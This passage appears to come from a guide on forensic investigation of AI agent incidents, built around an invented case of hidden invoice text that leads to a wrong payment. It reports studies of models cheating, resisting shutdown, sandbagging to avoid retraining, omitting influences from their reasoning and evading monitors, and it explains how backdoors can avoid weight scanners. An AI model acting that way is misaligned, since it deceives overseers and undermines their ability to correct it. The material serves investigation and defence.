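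Investigators who can read the model's probabilities need fewer runs, because they can measure how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear. Aditya and Gerson did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model that cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs. After each paragraph of its reasoning, they measured how likely the model was to continue with "But maybe we can cheat". The runs split into two groups within the first few paragraphs. About 80 per cent of the runs in one group ended in cheating, and few in the other did. The probability of one exact phrase is an imperfect measure, since a model can express the same plan in other words.

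### When either of two documents would have sufficed

Suppose invoices 7 and 9 both contain hidden text that names the same account, and investigators test every combination. The figures are again invented.

| Invoice 7 | Invoice 9 | Wrong payments in 100 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Hidden text | 46 |
| Clean | Hidden text | 40 |
| Hidden text | Clean | 41 |
| Clean | Clean | 1 |

This is the redundancy that defeats the but-for test: cleaning either invoice alone barely lowers the rate, while cleaning both almost eliminates the payment.

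In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that deals with such cases. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome depends on the event under some arrangement of the other circumstances. Under that arrangement, the outcome must still occur when the event does, and the event must not include anything superfluous.

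To test invoice 7, investigators may therefore suppose that invoice 9 was clean. The payment then depends on the hidden text in invoice 7, so that text counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the text in invoice 9. Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that investigators may hold other circumstances only at the values they actually had. Under that version, the two texts together are the cause, and each is part of it.

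The definition also helps when one document was only a backup. Suppose that on Friday the agent followed invoice 7 and then ignored invoice 9 because it had already paid the supplier. If invoice 7 had been clean, the agent would have followed invoice 9, so by the but-for test invoice 7 did not cause the payment. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets investigators hold fixed facts about what actually happened, in this case that the agent never acted on invoice 9. The payment then depends on invoice 7 alone. Investigators need the transcript to establish that fact, and they could reproduce it in a replay by preventing the agent from acting on invoice 9.

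Investigators using this definition can get different answers depending on which events they include, and ordinary conditions such as the clerk's request also count as causes. Halpern and Pearl wrote it for systems without chance, but investigators of an agent usually have to compare how often an outcome occurs.

*CausalFlow* (2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as inspiration, but its method is closer to the but-for test. A language model proposes several corrections to one step, and the software re-runs the later steps with each correction. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. Changing one step at a time can miss redundant causes, and a lucky re-run can make a harmless step look responsible. If an agent succeeds by luck in 5 per cent of re-runs, a harmless step has a 23 per cent chance of being counted as responsible after five re-runs.

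*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead measures how changing a step shifts the whole range of outcomes. It also uses Shapley values, which *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes as a way to detect events that are redundant or work only in combination. In the invented table, Shapley values assign 23 percentage points to invoice 7 and 22 to invoice 9, so neither invoice's contribution is missed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that *Causal Agent Replay* validated its method on only two synthetic causal models.

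### Changing the prompt to learn the motive

Researchers also change inputs to learn a model's motive for misbehaving, meaning the consideration that drove the behaviour, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI research group, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation.

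Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested a simpler explanation in a similar setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one by one and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down, so obeying meant leaving the task unfinished. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

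| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs, but it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent. Anything except immediately requesting the next problem counted as non-compliance, including looking at the files or trying to submit answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

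Google DeepMind concluded that unclear priorities explained the resistance in this setting, but did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. A thousand runs without resistance exclude only rates above about 0.3 per cent. Resistance also depended on the exact wording of the instructions. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* had found that increasingly explicit instructions reduced it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's later clarified prompts worked less well than its own. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study of thirteen models over more than 100,000 trials, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

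In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a reader objected that a model might see that staying on helps with its goals, yet give way to an explicit order, so stopping the behaviour with a new instruction would not show that this reasoning was absent. One of the researchers replied that the wish to finish the assigned task was enough to explain the results, and that they were not evidence for a more general drive. The version with shutdown after the task supports that reply, because Gemini complied even without the new instruction. But the objection is still a sound warning about method. If a rule against paying unlisted accounts stops the wrong payment, investigators have a remedy but still don't know why the agent chose that account.

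Aditya and Gerson extended this approach to cases with several possible motives. In one, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found a legal file showing that the company's product helped monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs, and in none when the file contained nothing troubling. Removing the ethical problem, by making the product monitor vehicles instead of people, lowered the rate to 35 per cent. Only a combination of changes lowered it to about 3 per cent.

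Some causes had no clear effect until the researchers removed others. Moving the company's operations from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure only from 65 to 59 per cent, which could have been chance. After they removed several other reasons to disclose, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same move lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent. An investigator who changed only one thing at a time would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

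In another experiment, on sandbagging (deliberately scoring badly), the model read in a file that it would be retrained rather than released if it scored above 50 per cent in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 per cent or lower in about 60 per cent of runs, apparently to protect itself, but its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya report in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that two separate sets of edits to clear up this confusion reduced sandbagging to 6.5 and 4.2 per cent. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

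The first set of edits included an instruction to ignore the passage about retraining, which might suppress the behaviour whatever the motive. The second set is more convincing because it included a statement that the consequences still applied, although the wording also implied that the developers had not meant models to see them. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, a reader disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. The researchers conceded that they had overstated the conclusion, since they could not read o3's full reasoning.

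### If the model takes the re-run for a test

A model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested, which would make the rate measured in the re-runs wrong. This suspicion is common in some experiments. When a shutdown experiment included an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini wondered in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge, compared with 33 per cent without the instruction.

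One reply is that an exact replay gives the model nothing new to notice, because it receives the same text as on Friday and has no memory of Friday. The objection applies when investigators have to change something, for example by substituting a simulated bank or leaving an odd gap in an email thread. If the agent already suspected a test during the incident, that suspicion may have contributed to what it did, so the replay should preserve whatever prompted the suspicion.

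Researchers can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Kimi K2.5 mentioned one in fewer than 10 per cent of the email runs, and it behaved nearly the same way in both groups. Aditya and Gerson saw signs that the model noticed the situation looked artificial, but none that it worked out what the test measured and adjusted to it. The comparison cannot detect a suspicion that the model never writes down.

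Gerson and Aditya also recommend making the situation more realistic. They criticise their own number game because no sensible tester would leave the answer's location in the program, so a model might take the game for a puzzle it was supposed to exploit. Investigators of a real incident have genuine emails and invoices to use, but their simulated bank still has to return believable confirmations.

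## Hardware faults, altered weights and poisoned training

A payment may go to the wrong account because a chip miscalculated, someone edited the weights, or planted training data taught the model to prefer that account. In each case, Friday's transcript would contain an ordinary request, ordinary invoices and the wrong transfer, so investigators have to examine the machines, the weights and the training data.

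### How often chips miscalculate

Silent data corruption usually comes from a defective chip. The chip calculates correctly most of the time but gives a wrong number for certain values, or at certain temperatures and voltages. The program doesn't crash and continues with the wrong number.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres corrupt data silently. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven types of machine, and they consider it a lower bound because their tests don't find every defect. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices.

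Defective chips make these errors only occasionally. Google checked AI chips it knew to be defective and found a median rate of 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

Suppose eight chips worked on the payment decision for one minute. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, and a defective chip makes an error every 45 days, the chance of a silent error in that minute is roughly 1 in 8 million. The true chance could be considerably higher, because some defective chips make errors far more often than the median one. Even so, a defective chip is an unlikely explanation for a single wrong payment unless other evidence points to a particular machine.

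A machine that passes its tests may still be defective. On one type of server, Google found only 12 per cent of the defective machines before putting them into use. It found 29 per cent through later tests, 49 per cent through records of crashes and other suspicious events, and the remaining 10 per cent through checks built into important software. Google returned selected chips to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of them. Mitra and colleagues explain that some of these chips may have been sound, and that manufacturers often cannot recreate the conditions of a data centre.

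### Damage during training

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so silent errors are much more likely there than in a single payment decision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training and attributed about 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of them, and cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later training job on about 32,000 chips, in which silent corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several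 days.

These counts include only errors that somebody noticed. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They trained identical models on both, using software that fixed the order of every calculation, so any difference had to come from the defect.

During initial training, the loss (the error measure engineers watch) was nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights drifted apart. When the researchers trained an existing model further on question sets, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from the healthy machines. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end, and the resulting model answered none of the questions in one set correctly, compared with 90.8 per cent for the model from the healthy machine.

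Close monitoring also affected the errors the researchers were trying to measure. Comparing every intermediate result slowed the machines down, and at least one then made fewer errors.

Automatic detectors miss many of these faults. The detector described in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71 per cent of the faults that researchers injected into one small model and 63 per cent in another, but fewer than half of the smallest faults. It raised a false alarm in 0.061 per cent of training steps. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the latest training step after an alarm limits the damage.

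If a developer released a model with undetected damage of this kind, every copy would contain it, so re-running the payment on a healthy machine would not remove the effect.

### A wrong number in a coherent run

When a hardware fault occurs while a model is running, the output may still read normally. For *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers flipped two randomly chosen bits in a model's weights and let an agent carry out complete tasks. Some runs were coherent but contained wrong numbers or wrong details in the agent's actions. Real defects may behave differently. In simulations of a graphics chip for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), faults left regular patterns across neighbouring calculations, and single-bit flips were a minority.

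In the payment case, the bank would probably have rejected a transfer with a random error in the account number, because European account numbers contain two check digits that catch nearly all such errors. A fault could more easily change the sum, which has no check digits, or lead the agent to pick another supplier's valid account.

To find a faulty machine in a training cluster, Meta repeats a short training run on smaller and smaller groups of machines until it isolates the one causing the error. With 1,000 machines, halving the group each time takes about ten rounds. This works only if the error recurs, and it may not. To test the machine that handled the payment, investigators must also know which machine it was. The model's provider may have recorded that, but the firm's transcript probably does not include it.

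### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Software faults can also degrade a model's output without raising an error. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 reports of such faults in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models. Its automated diagnosis tool identified the causes of 17 such faults, at an average cost of about 30 dollars each.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a harder case, in which three faults overlapped. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but they continued, and in late August the company opened an investigation.

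| Fault | When it began | Models affected | What users saw | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | Corrected the routing from 4 September |
| A wrong setting distorted the choice of the next token | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in program code | Reversed the change on 2 September |
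| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Inconsistent quality | Reversed the change from 4 September and replaced the faulty operation |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a model outputs. A compiler translates program code into instructions for a chip.)

The routing fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to reach the same server again. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict one another.

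The compiler bug's history went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. The following August they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

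The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. The bug's behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were turned on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which indicated that the problem was in the version compiled for Google's TPU chips.

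Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes and examples of strange output helped it find the other two faults, but it does not explain step by step how it did so. Its routine evaluations had missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had appeared. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

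Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug only for Haiku 3.5. It reversed the change for Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it could not reproduce the problem there. This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which made the errors and had exclusive access to the servers.

Suppose the payment agent had used Sonnet 4 and made its wrong transfer on 31 August. Its transcript might name the correct model and contain nothing unusual, even if the request had gone to the wrong server. A re-run in October would use repaired software and might never repeat the wrong transfer. Investigators would need the provider's list of changes and its routing records to learn that a fault could have been involved.

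### Checking the weights

An investigator with access to the weights file can compare its hash with the hash of the developer's released version, provided the suspect could not have replaced that second hash. A difference does not prove tampering, because providers often compress weights to save money.

The hash describes the file at the time of the check. An intruder could have replaced the weights on Friday and restored the original file on Saturday. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of what was loaded on Friday if the firm or its provider set it up beforehand. A processor with this feature hashes the software as it loads, and the system can include the weights. The processor then signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Investigators can compare the signed hashes from Friday with those of the approved versions. They have to trust the manufacturer,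 and the hashes cover only the files that the system was set up to include.

Neither check necessarily detects a change made in memory after loading. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia graphics chip, reducing the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 per cent. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors, was enough to stop early attacks of this kind. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a stronger attack aimed at chips with this protection.

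These bit flips disappear when the machine reloads the weights, so investigators who check later may find nothing wrong with the file, the hash or the re-runs. The effects could resemble those of a defective chip. Wrecking a model's accuracy is presumably much easier than making an agent pay one particular account, so this attack is an unlikely explanation for a targeted theft.

Some systems check the calculation itself. The method in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a protected part of the processor to verify the graphics chip's results, at least 11 times faster than recalculating them. It detected every corruption that researchers injected into the tested operations and rejected no correct results. *TensorCommitments* (2026) stores a commitment to the model's internal states, using 2 bytes per token. It detected about 96 per cent of attacks on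 a 13-billion-parameter model and slowed each run by less than 1 per cent, but it does not prove that the whole calculation was correct.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the cost by checking only a random selection of steps. If M steps are open to selection, b of them are wrong and the verifier checks s, the chance of missing every wrong step is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One plan for a 70-billion-parameter model has 161 such steps. If 20 of them are wrong and the verifier checks 16, it finds at least one wrong step about 89 per cent of the time. If only one step is wrong, it finds that step about 10 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore works well against a provider who persistently runs the wrong model, but poorly against a single error in a single decision.

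### Testing whether the model wrote the recorded text

Even without such a system, investigators can test the recorded text by feeding the recorded input and output into a trusted copy of the model. In one pass, the copy calculates how probable each recorded token was, given all the text before it. These probabilities should look normal if the claimed model wrote the text, but some tokens may be surprisingly improbable if somebody invented part of the output or used another model.

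Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a stricter version that uses the random seed, the starting value that determines all of a run's random choices. In common software for running models, each possible token gets a score from the model plus a random number multiplied by the temperature T. The software outputs the token with the highest total. With the recorded seed, investigators can recreate the random numbers and calculate which token should have won. The test measures the gap

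δ = (s_best + T × g_best) − (s_recorded + T × g_recorded)

where s is a token's score and g is its random number. In an invented example, the trusted copy gives the digit 7 the highest total, 12.40, at one position in the account number. If the record also contains a 7, the gap is zero. If it contains a 1 with a total of 12.38, the gap is 0.02, which rounding differences between machines could explain. A 1 with a total of 3.10 would leave a gap of 9.30, which would be very hard to explain as rounding.

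Karvonen and colleagues first ran three models correctly on different chips and software to learn which gaps are normal. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the correct runs. The team then introduced errors and looked for batches of text with unusually large average gaps, allowing false alarms on at most 1 per cent of correct batches.

Within 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits per number. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a milder kind of compression. For one model running on a mixture of chips, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in temperature. It also missed a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. A variant that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected both.

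Investigators also have to decide which variation to count as normal. One correct implementation of this model differed from the others about as much as a mildly compressed version did, so the researchers left it out when they defined the normal range. An investigator who included it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

If nobody recorded the seed, investigators can use only the ordinary probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as compression this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text. A dishonest provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. Gruber and Hilgert's catalogue of OpenClaw's files lists no seed, so that agent's records would probably allow only this weaker test. Its users usually couldn't run the test, because it requires the weights, which providers of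 closed models don't release.

A payment order may contain only a few dozen tokens, too few to detect a subtle change in the model. The rest of the run provides more text, but a fault that affected only one digit would hardly change the average. A very large gap at one token in the account number is worth investigating, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that a single token is rarely enough for a reliable answer.

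The result also depends on the recorded input being genuine. A forger could write a false invoice, run the real model on it and save the output, and the record would pass the check. A record of a real prompt injection also passes, because the unaltered model did write the response. If the developer's release was poisoned, the trusted copy has the same poison, so comparing against it reveals nothing unusual.

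### Poisoned training

A small amount of hostile training data can be enough to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. This kind of hidden weakness is called a backdoor.

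The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every model size tested and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Gibberish is a much simpler response than a payment to a criminal's account. In further tests, the researchers trained one model to switch from English to German, and another to comply with harmful requests, after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect, so an investigator who tests a reworded invoice could miss a backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German response.

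To trace a behaviour to its training data, investigators can use influence functions, which estimate how much less likely an output would be if the developer had left out a given document. The calculation uses the way the model's weights respond to training, and it requires both the weights and the training data. Investigators can rarely check the estimate by retraining the model without the suspect documents, because that is far too expensive for a large model. If they already suspect a particular phrase or account number, searching the data for it is simpler.

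A model may also reproduce parts of its training data. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a suspect model generate text freely, searches the output for memorised poison and ranks possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed harmful response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21 per cent. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that had learned to write insecure code.

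The scanner depends on the poison appearing in the text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor involved an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched model weights for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When an attacker arranged the training to avoid the parts of the model that the method scans, it identified the trigger in none of 16 backdoors. These backdoors were just as effective, so success against ordinary backdoors is weak evidence that the method would catch a careful attacker.

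Investigators of a real incident have an advantage over these scanners because the trigger may be in the transcript. As in an ordinary replay, they can remove parts of Friday's input to see which parts affect the payment. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account only when an invoice contains a meaningless reference code, and the code has no effect on a separately trained model. That would be good evidence of a backdoor, although the agent may instead have learned an odd association from harmless data.

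### The change to Grok's prompt

Changing a system prompt is much easier than poisoning a model. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes Grok answering a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussing attacks on white farmers.

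xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI said that it had investigated thoroughly and reversed the change.

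The explanation fits the symptoms. The same topic appeared in unrelated conversations, which suggests a shared instruction, and the replies began in the early hours of 14 May. But the explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in presenting the change as one person's misconduct. The time of the change could in principle be checked against server records, but xAI's statement is the only evidence in these reports that the change was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what happened to the staff involved.

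xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. Grok's prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing program code. Outsiders can now read them and follow later changes, but they still have to trust xAI that the published prompt is the one Grok uses. An independent investigator would want the prompt's full change history, the login records of whoever edited it and the messages in which anyone approved or objected to the edit.

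### Patterns that separate the causes

Investigators can narrow down the cause by repeating the payment decision with different machines, software versions and copies of the weights. The table applies when they have kept the input the same and run each combination often enough to see a difference.

| Where the wrong payment recurs | Most likely cause | What could produce the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
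| On one machine only | A defective chip | Someone tampering with that machine |
| On many machines, but only with one software version | A software fault | A prompt or configuration change released at the same time |
| With the suspect weights, but not with verified ones | Altered weights | A compressed or outdated copy that the provider installed openly |
| On sound machines with verified weights and the approved prompt | The system's own decision | Poisoned training, or a hostile input nobody has noticed |

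If the payment was the system's own decision, it should recur under the conditions in the last row at roughly the rate the model normally makes such mistakes. Hostile text in an invoice would also make the payment recur, so investigators have to rule that out first. They can rule out a poisoned release only as far as the available scanners and training data allow. If the payment never recurs, the fault may have been temporary, or the error may be rare.

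When a re-run is impossible, investigators can plot wrong payments by machine, software version and hour, and compare the pattern with the provider's changes. A cluster that begins with an update and ends when the provider reverses it suggests that the update was responsible. Timing alone cannot distinguish a fault from sabotage, since Grok's altered prompt also had a clear beginning.

The content of the errors is then more useful. Stray Thai characters in an English answer benefit nobody, whereas Grok's replies repeatedly promoted one political claim. Random faults in payments would tend to produce rejected account numbers, odd sums and transfers to various suppliers. Several wrong payments to the same new account would suggest that someone chose it. A single payment to an outdated account also benefits whoever still holds it, but may just be the agent's mistake.

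## The model's reasoning, activations and own account as evidence

If the model that made the payment is still available, investigators can also read the reasoning it wrote on Friday, recompute the activations behind its output, and ask it why it paid that account. The reasoning is the easiest to get because it is often already in the transcript, and Gruber and Hilgert point out that ordinary software leaves no comparable record. Friday's trace might contain the sentence "Invoice 7 gives new bank details, so I will use those", which seems to explain the payment. How much that sentence proves depends on how often models leave out what actually influenced them.

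### Planted hints

Researchers can measure this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note in the prompt that points to answer C. If the model switches to C, the note probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the note. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

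How often a model fails to mention a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones.

Suppose Friday's trace doesn't mention the hidden text in invoice 7. If the payment agent treated that text as R1 treated harmful hints, it would leave out a real influence only about 5 per cent of the time, so the text's absence from the trace would be good evidence that it had no effect. That absence would be very little evidence if the agent treated the text as R1 treated helpful hints, because it would then almost always leave the influence out. Hidden text that passes for a polite notice from the supplier may be closer to a helpful hint. Investigators can't assume R1's rates apply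 to another model and another task, but they can measure the agent's own rates by planting similar notices in re-runs.

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such cases in standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their written reasoning was still not always faithful to what produced the answer.

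*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared the reasoning of three models when they overrode a task they were supposed to follow faithfully. GPT-4o's reasoning was typically about the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Claude Sonnet's typically replaced the task with a safety assessment of the content. This looks responsible, and a reader can spot the substitution only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction. Investigators should therefore always assess a reasoning trace alongside the system prompt and the user's request.

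A trace is more trustworthy when the model needs the written steps to get the answer right. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found this. The payment agent probably needs written steps to match forty invoices to forty orders, but not to choose between two account numbers. The same paper cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

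### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can infer from a model's reasoning what it did and why. Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and says it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text.

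OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, some of which pressured the model to evade its monitors. The tests most relevant to an ordinary investigation applied no such pressure. In those, Astra carried out a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, then answered a question about what Astra had done. One type of test repeats the hint experiments. The researchers change something in the task, and the monitor must determine whether the change influenced the answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor recognises with the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every case.

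Astra's reasoning scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra writes less reasoning and more often leaves it empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

The gap remained on two sets of tasks. The planted change shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reason in each trace appeared unrelated to it. An investigator reading one such trace would find a complete and sensible explanation, and could detect the influence only by comparing many re-runs with and without the change.

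The models' word choice also caused problems. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI does not think this wording was necessarily deliberate.

Reasoning is still worth collecting, because monitors that could read it did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Investigators should also read what the agent wrote to the clerk, because Astra's final answers were sometimes more revealing than its predecessor's. In a set of health questions, they cited the planted information more often. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, though it had little to gain from reporting a decline.

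### What a trace can establish

If the record is genuine, a trace shows what text the model had written before it acted. That text was in the context window when the model computed the transfer order, so it was one of the inputs. If the sentence about new bank details appears before the order, the model had already taken those details from the invoice, which rules out, for example, the explanation that it never opened the file.

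A trace can't rule out other influences on the decision. An entry in the agent's memory file may have already made the new account the likely choice before the agent wrote the sentence about invoice 7. Investigators can partly test for this by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. In the payment case, investigators could change the account number in the reasoning and leave the invoice unchanged. If the payment order contains the edited number, the model was using what it had written. If the order still contains the number from the invoice, the written reasoning had less influence than it appeared to.

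### Recomputing the activations

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates the list. The last layer turns it into a prediction of the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations.

Operators seldom store activations because they take up too much space. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at 2 bytes each, produces almost a megabyte of activations per token, so a run of 50,000 tokens would fill 48 gigabytes.

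Investigators don't need a stored copy of the activations if they have the same weights and the exact text that was in the context window, including the reasoning. The activations depend only on those two things, apart from small rounding differences, so investigators can run Friday's transcript through the model in a single pass and read the activations at any layer and any word. If the model runs on a provider's servers and returns only summaries of its reasoning, only the provider can do this.

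The result is what an intact model computes from that text, which may differ from what happened on Friday. If a defective chip produced a wrong number, or an intruder altered the activations while the model was running, the recomputed values will look normal. If somebody added a passage to the transcript afterwards, the model will process it like the rest of the text.

### A linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one property out of the activations:

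p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The fraction then turns the sum into a probability p. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from many texts with known labels and adjust w and b until the formula predicts the labels.

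In an invented example with three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.5. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82 per cent.

For the payment case, investigators could train a probe on re-runs in which the agent either follows or ignores an instruction it found in a document. They would then apply the probe to the recomputed activations from just before the transfer. A high value would suggest that the model was in the same state as when it follows such instructions.

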